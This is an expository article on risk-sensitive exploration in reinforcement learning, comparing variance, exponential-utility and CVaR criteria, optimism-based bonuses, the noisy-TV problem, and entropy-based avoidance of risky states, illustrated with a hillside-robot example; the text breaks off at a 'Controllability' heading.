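# Risk-sensitive exploration in reinforcement learning: avoiding high-variance regions for safety

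## Exploration, noise and risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its later choices towards actions that have led to high rewards. Researchers use the method to control robots, play games and run other complex systems. The learner doesn't know at first what its actions lead to, so it has to try some of them. A bad trial wastes a little computing time in a simulator but may crash a real helicopter.

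Risk-sensitive exploration is the study of how danger should affect what a learner tries. Most exploration theory favours the actions the learner knows least about, because trying them yields the most information. Another line of work steers the learner away from states and actions whose returns vary widely, on the view that a wide spread probably includes serious failures. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the learner's lack of knowledge and the second concerns variability in the returns, though both are called uncertainty.

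### The learning loop

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, described in Law's *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2005). It consists of a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and an expected reward for each transition. Given the current state and action, how the learner reached that state doesn't affect what happens next. At each step the learner observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

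The return is the sum of rewards that follow from a state or an action. Most work discounts it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. When chance is involved, the return differs from one run to the next, and the usual goal is to maximize its average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "return" for the average itself, but here it means the sum, because a discussion of risk needs a name for the quantity that varies.

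Suppose a robot carries parcels across a hillside and has two routes. The short route gives a return of 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls and the return is -50. The long route always gives 6. The average return for the short route is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (-50) = 7, so a learner that had these figures and maximized only the average would take the short route.

The learner has to estimate them, usually with a critic, a learned function that predicts the return of an action. If the critic predicts 7 for the short route and the robot arrives safely with 10, the prediction was 3 too low. On a longer task, the learner can update its predictions before the run ends. After each step, it compares its prediction with the reward it received plus the (discounted) prediction for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and the learner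 moves its old prediction a fraction of the way towards the new figure. An ordinary critic stores only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, which for the short route has a tall spike at 10 and a small one at -50.

Suppose the robot falls on its first trip by the short route. Its estimate for that route drops far below 6, and if it always takes the action with the best record, it will never try the short route again or discover that it is losing one unit of average return on every trip. A learner must therefore explore, which means taking some actions to learn about their results rather than because they look best now. Exploring can also lose reward. The textbook illustration is a slot machine with several arms and a fixed number of pulls, where each pull used to check a doubtful arm leaves one fewer for the best arm found so far. Theorists use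 regret to measure the reward lost over the whole of learning compared with acting optimally from the start. If the goal is to maximize average return, a robot that stays on the long route for 1,000 trips has a regret of 1,000.

The simplest exploration rules choose actions partly at random. Under ε-greedy selection, the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Boltzmann selection gives every action some probability, which is larger for actions with higher estimated values. Both rules account for danger only through these estimates. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) point out that ε-greedy exploration of a helicopter-hovering task may produce constant crashes. More fundamentally, they note that a learner with no prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state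 before it can label it undesirable.

### Noise and ignorance

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a coin of unknown bias to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. After enough tosses, the doubt about the bias all but disappears, but the next toss remains as random as the first. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.14 after ten tosses and about 0.014 after a thousand, while the chance of tails on the next toss is 30% in both cases.

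Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the learner gathers more.

The hillside example involves both ignorance and noise. The long route has no noise, but a robot that has never taken it knows nothing about it. The short route is always noisy. Even after a million trips, when the robot knows the probability of a fall to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, one trip in twenty will still end in a fall. A robot with little data can also miss the noise. If it makes ten trips by the short route, it has a 60% chance of seeing no fall (0.95 to the tenth power), and it will then have recorded ten returns of 10, with zero variance.

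O'Donoghue focuses on ignorance because it is the kind of uncertainty that is useful for exploration. A learner drawn towards it goes where it has not been. The general principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if each uncertain option were as good as the evidence still allows. Upper confidence bounds are a well-known way to do this. He notes that in finance and insurance, "risk" means the randomness of the payoff itself, which people there commonly try to avoid. A learner could therefore consistently seek out what it doesn't know and avoid noise, provided it could tell the two apart. One widely used measure of ignorance is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models.

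Terms vary a good deal between papers. In their survey, García and Fernández call noise "inherent uncertainty" and ignorance "parameter uncertainty". Like economists, Law speaks of decisions under risk when probabilities describe the possible outcomes and of decisions under uncertainty when no such probabilities are available. In the helicopter paper, García and Fernández define the risk of a state by unfamiliarity alone: it is 0 if the state lies within a set distance of something in the learner's memory, and 1 otherwise. By that definition, the long route is risky until the robot has tried it, and a familiar stretch of the short route is not, although García and Fernández assume that the familiar region contains no states that cause damage.

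### Three ways to score a gamble

A learner that can predict a spread of returns still needs a rule for how much the spread matters. One way to express this is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff that an agent would find as attractive as the gamble. For an agent that cares only about averages, the short route has a certainty equivalent of 7. A risk-averse agent assigns it a lower value and takes the long route if that value is below 6.

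The variance penalty is the most direct rule:

score = mean − k × variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and k sets how heavily it counts. A safe trip by the short route lands 3 above the mean and a fall lands 57 below it, so the variance is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 3,249 = 171. Falls are 5% of trips but account for 95% of the variance. The long route has no variance and scores 6 whatever k is. The short route scores 7 − 171k, which drops below 6 when k exceeds 1/171, or about 0.006. This threshold is small because variance is in squared units, and the size of k means little without the scale of the rewards. A long-standing criticism of variance is that deviations above the mean increase it just as deviations below do.

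Exponential utility works by transforming the return before averaging it. In its risk-averse form the certainty equivalent is

−(1/β) × log of the average of exp(−β × return), with β greater than 0.

Bad returns become very large numbers under this transformation and dominate the average. When β is small, the result is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so the exponential rule and the variance penalty nearly agree. On the hillside, the switch to the long route comes at a β of about 0.0117 under the approximation and about 0.0098 under the full formula, which also responds to the skew created by the distribution's long tail of bad returns. The sign of the parameter is worth checking when comparing papers. García and Fernández's survey states in one place that a positive value means risk aversion, and a few paragraphs later gives a formula in which a positive value rewards variance.

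Exponential utility is mathematically convenient because the certainty equivalent of two independent gambles taken together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. O'Donoghue notes that no other utility has this property, if the plain average counts as a special case of exponential utility. This property lets a learner split the value of a long sequence into the value of the next step plus the value of the rest, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) lists two practical drawbacks: the parameter has no direct interpretation in terms of variance, and the values can grow exponentially with it, which causes numerical trouble. For example, with β set to 1, a fall on the hillside enters the calculation as exp(50), a number with 22 digits.

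Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. The fraction has to be stated, since papers write the level in different ways. *R2L* (2025) defines CVaR as the average of the lowest quantiles up to the chosen level, which is the definition needed when that level falls within a block of identical outcomes. Among the worst 10% of trips by the short route, half are falls, which return -50, and half are ordinary trips, which return 10, so the CVaR is 0.5 × (-50) + 0.5 × 10 = -20. The long route's CVaR is much better, at 6 for every level. For any fraction f of at least 5%, the short route's CVaR is 10 − 3/f, which stays below the long route's until f reaches 75%.

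Some designers use a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists among common risk measures. In the hillside example, a weight of 4% on the 10% CVaR and 96% on the mean is enough to shift the choice to the long route.

All three rules can recommend the long route here, but they measure different things. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* observes that CVaR concerns the tail, while variance concerns the overall spread. It adds that manufacturing engineers still prefer the variance penalty because process variability is itself the fault they want to remove. For a robot that might fall off a hillside, the tail seems the more natural thing to measure.

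### From control theory to learning

This way of thinking is older than reinforcement learning. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find the policy with the highest certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with one procedure for processes of limited length and another for processes that run forever. Their planning method requires the probabilities to be known in advance. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the subject to learning, warned that expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion, and proposed judging a policy by its worst possible outcome instead. In one of his examples, reproduced by García and Fernández, one policy averages 311 with a worst case of 44, and another always returns 310 (leaving aside a small term common to both). Heger's criterion prefers the second policy despite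 its lower average. His algorithm, Q̂-learning, can lower an estimate but never raise it, so one fall would permanently fix the short route's estimate at -50, however rare falls might be. Later tests found that such pessimism could do more harm than good.

In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier transformed the TD errors instead of the returns. As Law explains their rule, the learner multiplies the error by 1 − κ when an outcome is better than predicted and by 1 + κ when it is worse, where κ lies between -1 and 1 and positive values mean caution. With a positive κ, bad outcomes therefore lower a prediction more than good ones raise it. If each trip on the short route is treated as a single step, a κ of 0.5 makes the prediction settle around 1.8 instead of 7, and the robot takes the long route when κ is above about 0.15. Mihatsch and Neuneier were partly motivated by the fact that exponential utility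 had no obvious learning algorithm that worked without a model of the environment. Borkar had supplied one for some problems at about the same time. For discounted problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) claims the first algorithms of the Q-learning type, the best-known family of model-free methods.

García and Fernández surveyed this work in 2015 and divided it into two groups. Some methods change the objective, which is what the learner tries to maximise. These include Heger's worst case, the variance and exponential criteria, and cost constraints, which limit a harm signal that the designer measures separately from reward. (A limit of two falls per hundred trips would let the robot use the short route 40% of the time.) Other methods keep the ordinary objective and change the exploration, either by drawing on outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations,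 or by using a measure of risk to help choose which actions the learner tries.

### Caution in the goal and caution in the search

García and Fernández distinguish risk-averse objectives from risk-averse exploration. A risk-averse objective penalises the final policy for variable or bad outcomes. Risk-averse exploration means acting cautiously while learning, whatever the final goal. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both can make a robot avoid hillsides.

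A robot that has a risk-averse objective, such as the 10% CVaR, and explores in the ordinary way will end up on the long route, but only after it falls on the short route and learns that it is dangerous. Until the first fall, its records for the short route contain only returns of 10, so every criterion described above, including the cautious ones, ranks that route first. On average, the first fall comes on the twentieth trip. In this case, the risk-averse objective gives no protection against that first fall.

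García and Fernández's helicopter paper uses the reverse combination. The learner still aims for a near-optimal return and is cautious only in how it explores. It starts from a safe but mediocre policy, adds small random variations, and returns to the safe policy whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. Law also wanted caution to affect only the choice of actions. She argued that a learner that builds pessimism into its value estimates loses track of the true long-run value of its actions and may become too timid.

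In practice, caution in the objective and caution in exploration affect each other. A learner acts on its current estimates, so changing the objective also changes which actions it tries. For this reason, García and Fernández concede that their second category, changes to exploration, strictly contains their first, changes to the objective. Exploration can also change the estimates. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, updates each value using the action the learner actually takes next, even if that action is a random experiment. If those experiments sometimes send a robot over an edge, the path beside the edge gets a lower value. Law therefore describes Sarsa as more pessimistic than Q-learning, which updates as though the learner always took the action with the highest estimated value next.

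García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but safety during learning is a very different demand from safety after deployment. A training-time failure is a crash, fall or other unsafe event that happens while the system is still learning. For example, a robot that has come to prefer the long route but still tries the short one on a tenth of its trips can expect five falls over 1,000 further trips. If exploration is then switched off, the finished policy has none. A paper that reports only the finished policy would show no falls, which may be fair if the training took place in a simulator. The 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition ranked its helicopter entries by their performance after the learning phase, so a crash during learning did not count directly. An owner who has to train on the real machine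 would want to know how many failures to expect during training.

Researchers have also disagreed about when in training the learner should be cautious. Law reports that Mihatsch and Neuneier suggested keeping κ small until the learning settles and raising it in later runs. That order suits someone who cares about the final policy, but it does little to protect a robot that can fall early in training. In 2001, Geibel proposed roughly the opposite, starting from a policy that comes close to minimising the probability of a fatal state, then giving the return more weight for as long as the number of safe states does not shrink. This looks better suited to training on real equipment, but García and Fernández point out that the learner estimates that probability from experience, so it must reach the fatal states repeatedly to estimate it well.

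## The case for optimism

A learner that overrates an option will choose it, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. But if it underrates an option, it may never correct the mistake, like the hillside robot that falls once and never goes back. Optimists conclude that a learner should overestimate on purpose. An optimistic choice either turns out well or produces evidence that the option is worse than the learner thought, so an overestimate lasts for only a limited number of trials. Theorists can count those trials to bound regret.

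### How optimism limits regret

The simplest setting is the slot machine with several arms, which researchers call a bandit. UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The square root is the bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and grows slowly while the learner pulls other arms, so the learner never abandons an arm for good.

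The regret bound can be proved in a few lines. With high probability, each arm's true mean lies within one bonus of its observed average. Suppose the learner pulls an arm whose true mean is Δ below the best. That arm's score must be at least as high as the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true mean. But the inferior arm's score is at most its true mean plus two bonuses, so two bonuses must be at least Δ. Rearranging gives n ≤ 8 × ln t / Δ². With a gap of 0.1 and a million pulls, the learner pulls the inferior arm at most roughly 11,000 times and loses about 1,100 units of reward, compared with 100,000 if it pulled that arm every time.

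On the hillside, returns span 60 units, from -50 to 10, so the bonus has to be 60 times larger. Suppose the robot tries each route once, falls on the short one, and then takes the long route four more times. The short route now scores about 64 and the long route about 57, so the robot takes the short route again on its seventh trip. The optimistic rule corrects the mistake that would have trapped a greedy learner, but it does so by sending the robot back to where it fell, which assumes that a robot that has fallen can get up and try again.

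### A larger bonus for noisier options

UCB1 gives the same bonus to any two arms that the learner has pulled equally often. That wastes information, because a noisy arm's mean takes more samples to pin down. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, analysed a rule called UCB-V that uses the variance of each arm's past rewards. In its usual form, with b for the range of possible rewards, the rule is

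score = average reward so far + √(2 × variance × ln t / n) + 3b × ln t / n

Suppose the learner has tried two arms 100 times each by time 1,000. The square-root term is √(2 × 6.9 / 100), or about 0.37, for an arm whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.037 for an arm whose standard deviation is 0.1. The last term guards against a small sample that happens to miss the noise, like ten trips by the short route without a fall. This term is the same for both arms. It can be large early on (0.41 here if rewards span two units), but it shrinks faster than the square-root term.

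UCB-V therefore favours noisy arms only while the noise leaves their means uncertain. By time 100,000, after 10,000 pulls, the noisy arm's square-root term has dropped from 0.37 to 0.048. Accounting for variance also lets the learner discard inferior, low-variance arms quickly. If the square-root term were the whole bonus, ruling out an arm with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take a hundredth of the pulls needed for an arm with a standard deviation of 1.

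These guarantees concern average regret over many runs, and regret in a single run can be much higher. If the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls, the learner may neglect it for a very long time, because the bonus of a neglected arm grows only with the logarithm of t. Audibert and colleagues proved that the probability of unusually large regret falls off slowly for all rules of this family on nearly all bandit problems. They therefore warned that the rules might not suit a risk-averse decision maker. However, optimism can also be used for goals other than average return. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) applies it to exponential utility.

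### When noise passes for novelty

UCB1 and UCB-V count how often the learner has tried each option. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so designers need a substitute for these counts. Many have used surprise, giving the learner a bonus equal to its error in predicting what it will see next. In a predictable world, this error shrinks as the learner gains experience. But if a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25, so the learner keeps receiving the bonus. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the learner an action that changed the channel. The learner then progressed towards the goal much more slowly. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

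Burda and colleagues also proposed a partial fix, random network distillation, in which the learner predicts the output of a fixed random network for each observation. The same observation always produces the same output, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar observation. A screen that keeps showing images unlike any before could still keep the learner watching.

Return variance is another flawed substitute for estimation error in an exploration bonus, although a distributional critic provides it with almost no extra computation. The spread in the critic's predictions mixes noise with estimation error, and only the estimation error fades with more data. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a ten-armed bandit. The arms' means came from a standard normal distribution, and the best arm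 had a standard deviation of 1 while the others had 5. A learner that scored each arm by its mean plus its standard deviation kept choosing the noisy arms, because the bonus gave them a permanent advantage of 4, which is more than the best arm's lead in means is likely to be.

The fault looks worse in the hillside example because nearly all of the short route's variance comes from falls. The bonus would therefore reward the robot for falling, which its owner wants to prevent.

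Mavrin and colleagues made two changes. They multiplied the bonus by c × √(ln t / t), which shrinks over time, and they measured spread only above the median. The second change removes the perverse reward on the hillside, where every outcome from the median upwards is 10, so the bonus is zero. The first change is crude because it reduces optimism over time in a way that doesn't separate noise from ignorance. UCB-V divides by the number of times the learner has tried an action, whereas this schedule divides by total time, so the multiplier shrinks just as fast for an action the learner has hardly tried as for one it knows thoroughly.

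Even so, the method worked well in tests. Across 49 Atari games, it collected 483% more cumulative reward on average than the same distributional learner with ε-greedy exploration, though a few very large gains, such as the one in *Venture*, can dominate such an average. Holding the multiplier constant made performance in *Venture* much worse. In CARLA, a driving simulator where the agent lost one point for each collision or other infraction, the method learned faster than the methods it was compared with.

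Mavrin and colleagues then changed only how the trained driver chose its actions, using the 10% quantile of the predicted return (the level the return falls below one time in ten) instead of the mean. Over 1,000 test episodes, the cautious driver strayed into the opposite lane once every 4.55 km instead of every 1.35 km, and hit a pedestrian once every 52 km instead of every 16 km. It hit other cars about twice as often, but at less than half the average impact. The collisions during training happened in a simulator, and an optimist can cite the test results as evidence that a learner may explore boldly and still drive cautiously afterwards.

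Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, argued that the fading bonus still pushes the learner towards risk. In their test case, the learner starts in the middle of a chain of five states. The left end gives a reward of about 10, while the right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, an average of 9. Both the standard deviation and Mavrin and colleagues' upper-half measure are about 4 at the right end and almost zero at the left, so the bonus outweighs the one-point difference in means until the multiplier drops below about a quarter. With c set to 50, as in both papers, that takes roughly half a million steps, even if the learner knows both distributions perfectly from the start.

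Cho and colleagues address this by randomising the learner's attitude to risk. Before each choice, the learner draws random weights for the predicted quantiles, so it sometimes emphasises good outcomes and sometimes bad ones. The weights get closer to equal over time, and the learner updates its predictions with the undistorted distribution. Cho and colleagues prove that the method converges to the policy with the best average return, and they report better results than other distribution-based methods on 55 Atari games. Random weights stop the learner from consistently favouring noisy actions, but the robot can still fall on a trip when the weights happen to emphasise good outcomes.

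Other methods, such as *OVD-Explorer* (2023), keep the optimism about what the agent hasn't learned but add a penalty for noise. Information-directed sampling weighs the information gained from an action against the reward the agent expects to lose by taking it.

### Optimism about ignorance alone

The best way for an optimistic learner to handle the noisy TV problem is to use an exploration bonus that measures only its ignorance. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner, DEVOTE, that comes close to this. It starts with a fixed random function of states and actions, and trains a second network to cancel that function wherever the learner has been. The remainder is larger in unfamiliar places. This calculation doesn't use the reward or the next state, so a random payoff doesn't inflate the bonus.

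A bonus for the current state alone is not enough, because the nearest unknown territory may be a hundred steps away. DEVOTE therefore uses TD learning to train another network to predict future novelty, just as an ordinary critic predicts future reward. One policy maximises predicted reward plus predicted novelty and gathers all the data, while a separate policy maximises only predicted reward.

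Earlier versions of this idea were fragile, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues found some of the reasons. In a simple curve-fitting test, an ensemble of ten networks made confident predictions in the gaps between clusters of training data. When the random function and the reward shared one training target, the random function contaminated the value estimates. The exploring policy also tended to stall as more of its neurons became inactive, unless the researchers periodically moved its weights partway back to random values.

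With these repairs, DEVOTE visited more of the state space than four rival methods in a spiral maze and a simulated running task, and it matched the best of them on a grid puzzle. It also earned the highest return on two harder control tasks with misleading rewards and a distant goal. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantees. They measured exploration by the fraction of the state space that the learner visits at least once, so reaching a dangerous state, such as the foot of a cliff, raises the score as much as reaching a safe one.

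A single parameter can make a learner either optimistic or cautious about what it doesn't know. In *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), the learner keeps a probability distribution over how its environment works and values each action at a chosen quantile of what might follow. A quantile above the true expected value acts as an exploration bonus that is largest where the learner knows least, and a low quantile has the opposite effect.

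### Rewarding the best of several tries

Some recent objectives produce exploration without an exploration bonus. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that exploring is pointless for a learner that gets only one try. Its objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M actions drawn from it, averaged over the learner's beliefs about the actions' values.

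In their first example, exactly one of two arms pays 1, and the learner thinks there is a 75% chance that it is arm A. With one try, the learner should always choose A. With two tries, choosing A twice wastes the second try. The best policy chooses A with probability 0.75 on each try, which raises the chance of finding the paying arm from 75% to about 81%. With five tries, the best probability of choosing A falls to about 0.57.

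In another example, one arm always pays 2, while the other is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Under ReMax with two tries, the best policy picks the uncertain arm about 31% of the time. This is sensible if the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the arm, because a learner that finds an arm worth 10 can keep using it. The preference for uncertain arms disappears as evidence establishes what each arm is worth. In tests on ten-armed bandits, ReMax had cumulative regret comparable to that of standard optimistic rules.

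If the uncertainty is noise, the same formula rewards luck. The best of two trips by the short route averages 9.85, compared with 7 for a single trip, because a fall affects the score only when both trips end in one. Objectives that target a high quantile of the return are also risk-seeking. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) explains that high quantiles emphasise the upper tail, while low ones emphasise poor outcomes. Low quantiles can still mislead. On the hillside, any quantile above 5% gives the short route a score of 10, because only 5% of trips end in a fall.

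Researchers who train language models to reason have adopted best-of-several objectives. Nishimori and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 that train for pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K, and the slope of this function determines how much a small improvement in p counts. With K at 8, an improvement on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts about 7.5 times as much as under the ordinary objective, while the same improvement on a problem it solves half the time counts about a sixteenth as much. Training therefore favours unusual approaches that occasionally solve a hard problem over greater reliability on problems the model can already solve.

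Nishimori and colleagues point out that this work usually assumes fixed rewards that a program can verify, while ReMax allows for uncertainty about the rewards. For safety, it matters more that seven wrong proofs waste only computing time. An objective that counts only the best attempt suits tasks where failed attempts can be discarded, but not robotics, where a failed attempt can break the robot.

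### Exploring to destruction

Most regret bounds assume ergodicity, meaning that the learner can eventually reach any state from any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption.

The agents considered here are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the strong version of the guarantee, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best achievable value with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average shortfall over time has to go to zero. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent lying at the bottom of a ravine counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

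The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Given these premises, every event you could name either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Under the weak guarantee, the event may remain accessible at moments that become vanishingly rare. If the event is the agent's destruction, either something destroys the agent or it ends up with no recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the latter condition incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would ordinarily have such opportunities.

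The proof uses a hypothetical environment. Suppose the agent has jumped off a certain ledge 99 times, survived, and resolved never to do it again. Some computable environment matches the real one so far, except that the hundredth jump leads to maximal reward forever. The agent has no evidence against this environment, and its guarantee must hold there too, so it has to jump again. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps and to any other action, so the agent must try everything infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

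Optimists can reply that the guarantee is far stronger than anyone needs. The agent jumps only because its designers did not rule out an environment in which the hundredth jump brings a very large reward. UCB1 has a much weaker guarantee, which covers bandits, where no pull can prevent later ones. Cohen and colleagues note that optimism guarantees optimality only in a restricted set of environments. The theorem does not apply if designers can exclude implausible environments or train the agent in a simulator that restarts after every crash. It also concerns an infinite future and does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, so a machine with a limited working life might be retired before then.

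The reply is correct about the theorem, but the practical danger remains. Cohen and colleagues observe that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps when traps exist. A learner that wrongly assumes it can recover from anything is worse off than one with the wrong model of the noise, because the false assumption may be fatal the first time it matters.

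An agent that gives up the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian learner choosing between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives nothing until some unknown date, then 1 afterward. The learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the date will come or never come. Testing the second action early is worthwhile. But if a test at step 100 still gives nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.46, so the learner settles for 0.5. It may miss something better. One of the three researchers recalls accepting that risk as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and decided not to find out. The researchers propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

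The theorem also applies to learners that avoid high-variance states. Any agent with the guarantee must eventually try everything, whatever bonus or penalty guides its exploration, so such a learner can avoid this requirement only by giving up the guarantee and never exploring some of those states.

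## The case for avoiding unpredictable states

A learner that gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality needs a rule for which states to avoid. One proposed rule is to prefer states where actions have predictable effects. A robot on firm ground can walk beside an edge without going over it, while a robot on ice may slide over even if it steers correctly. Predictable states are also quicker to learn about, because noise makes a learner's estimates converge more slowly.

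Much of this work comes from McGill University, where the computer scientist Doina Precup supervised Law's thesis and co-wrote three of the later papers. It reversed an approach that Ratitch and Precup took in 2003. According to Law, they rewarded a learner for taking actions with unpredictable results, because such actions led to a wider variety of states and made its coverage of the environment more even.

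### Risk as entropy and low reward

Law's method needs a model of the environment, meaning the probability of each next state and the expected reward for each action. The designer can supply the model, or the learner can build one by counting what happens. The learner uses it to compute the entropy of each action, a standard measure of unpredictability:

entropy = −(sum over next states of probability × log of probability)

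Entropy is zero when one next state is certain and highest when all of them are equally likely. Law's risk measure, which she adapted from Yang and Qiu, combines entropy with the reward expected on the next step:

risk = λ × entropy − (1 − λ) × expected reward / largest expected reward

The reward term is divided by the largest absolute expected reward among the actions available in that state, so it stays on the same scale in every state. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only reward counts, to 1, where only entropy counts.

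The learner then mixes risk with its estimate of the action's long-term value:

score = p × (1 − risk) + (1 − p) × estimated value

Here p controls how cautious the learner is. The scores replace the estimated values in the Boltzmann rule, so riskier actions become less likely but remain possible. After each action, the learner updates its value estimates with the ordinary Sarsa or Q-learning rule, which does not account for risk.

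Entropy depends only on probabilities. On the hillside, the short route has an entropy of about 0.20 (using natural logarithms), and it would have the same entropy if the penalty for a fall were 5 or 5,000, or if 95% of trips ended in a fall. A certain fall has zero entropy. The reward term therefore has to account for how severe and how likely a fall is.

Entropy and variance can also rank actions differently, as one of Law's examples shows. One action gives a reward of 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.8. Another has four possible outcomes: rewards of 210 and 190 with probability 0.2 each, and two outcomes of 33.3 with probability 0.3 each. Both actions average 100. Law calls the two-outcome action less risky, partly because its effects are more predictable, and its entropy is lower, at 0.50 compared with 1.37. But its standard deviation is higher, at 100 compared with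 about 82, so a variance penalty would favour the four-outcome action.

The scoring rule has a side effect that Law disliked. When two actions are equally risky, caution only shrinks the difference between their values, which makes the choice more random. Suppose one action is worth 0.2 more than another and the Boltzmann temperature is 0.05, as in her experiments. The learner picks the worse action 1.8% of the time without caution and about 17% of the time with p at 0.6.

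### Falling off the cliff

Law tested the method on two versions of a 20 by 20 grid, one with a cliff close to the agent's path and one with the cliff far away. The agent moved up, down, left or right, and 20% of the time it slipped into a cell next to the one it intended. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for falling off the cliff, and 0 for every other step. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each. The risk measure covered the next two steps, so that the agent could avoid cells from which a single slip might be fatal.

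When Law supplied the true model, intermediate levels of caution did best, scoring higher than ordinary Boltzmann exploration from the start of training. Full caution (p = 1) did badly in the grid with the nearby cliff. With no weight on long-term value, nothing drew the agent towards a distant goal, so it wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode. About 70% of episodes still ended in a fall. That is only one fall in roughly 57,000 steps, so counting failures per step would make the agent look very safe, even though it failed at its task more often than it succeeded. The policy it learned was nevertheless fairly good when tested, which Law attributes to the amount of experience it gathered in such long episodes.

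A learner that had to build its own model needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score, and its final policy was much worse. With the cliff close by, a cautious Sarsa learner could end up with a worse policy than one using plain Boltzmann exploration. Q-learning suffered less, and with the cliff far away, caution helped whether or not the learner had the true model. The results with a learned model matter more for safety than those with a supplied one, because an agent that already knows where the cliff is has much less need to explore. An agent building its own model is least able to judge risk at the start, when it has the most to learn about what could destroy it.

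Law also compared her method, with p at 0.6, to two rules that seek out neglected parts of the environment. A counter-based rule favours the states the agent has visited least, and a recency-based rule favours actions it hasn't tried lately. In the grid with the distant cliff, these rules tend to send the agent towards the cliff, even though the agent could reach the goal without going near it. The risk-directed agent did better than both rules in training and in testing, except when it had to learn its own model with the cliff nearby.

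Avoiding unpredictability probably contributes little to this success. The agent slips with the same probability throughout the grid, so entropy hardly separates one action from another when the model is correct. The expected-reward term must be the main reason the agent stays away from the cliff. To see the effect of entropy, Law had to build another grid, where moves were reliable except in a slippery patch. An agent guided only by entropy stayed far from the patch. One guided only by expected reward also went around it, but much closer, while an agent using ordinary Boltzmann exploration went straight through. Law used this grid to compare routes, so it is evidence that entropy changes where an agent goes, but not that it prevents falls.

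She acknowledges that if a cliff lies between a cautious agent and its food, the agent will stay on the safe side until it runs out of resources. She points to an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that had to choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave none or six with equal probability. At 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, the birds preferred the reliable feeder. At 1°C, when three seeds were not enough, they preferred the variable one.

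### Controllability

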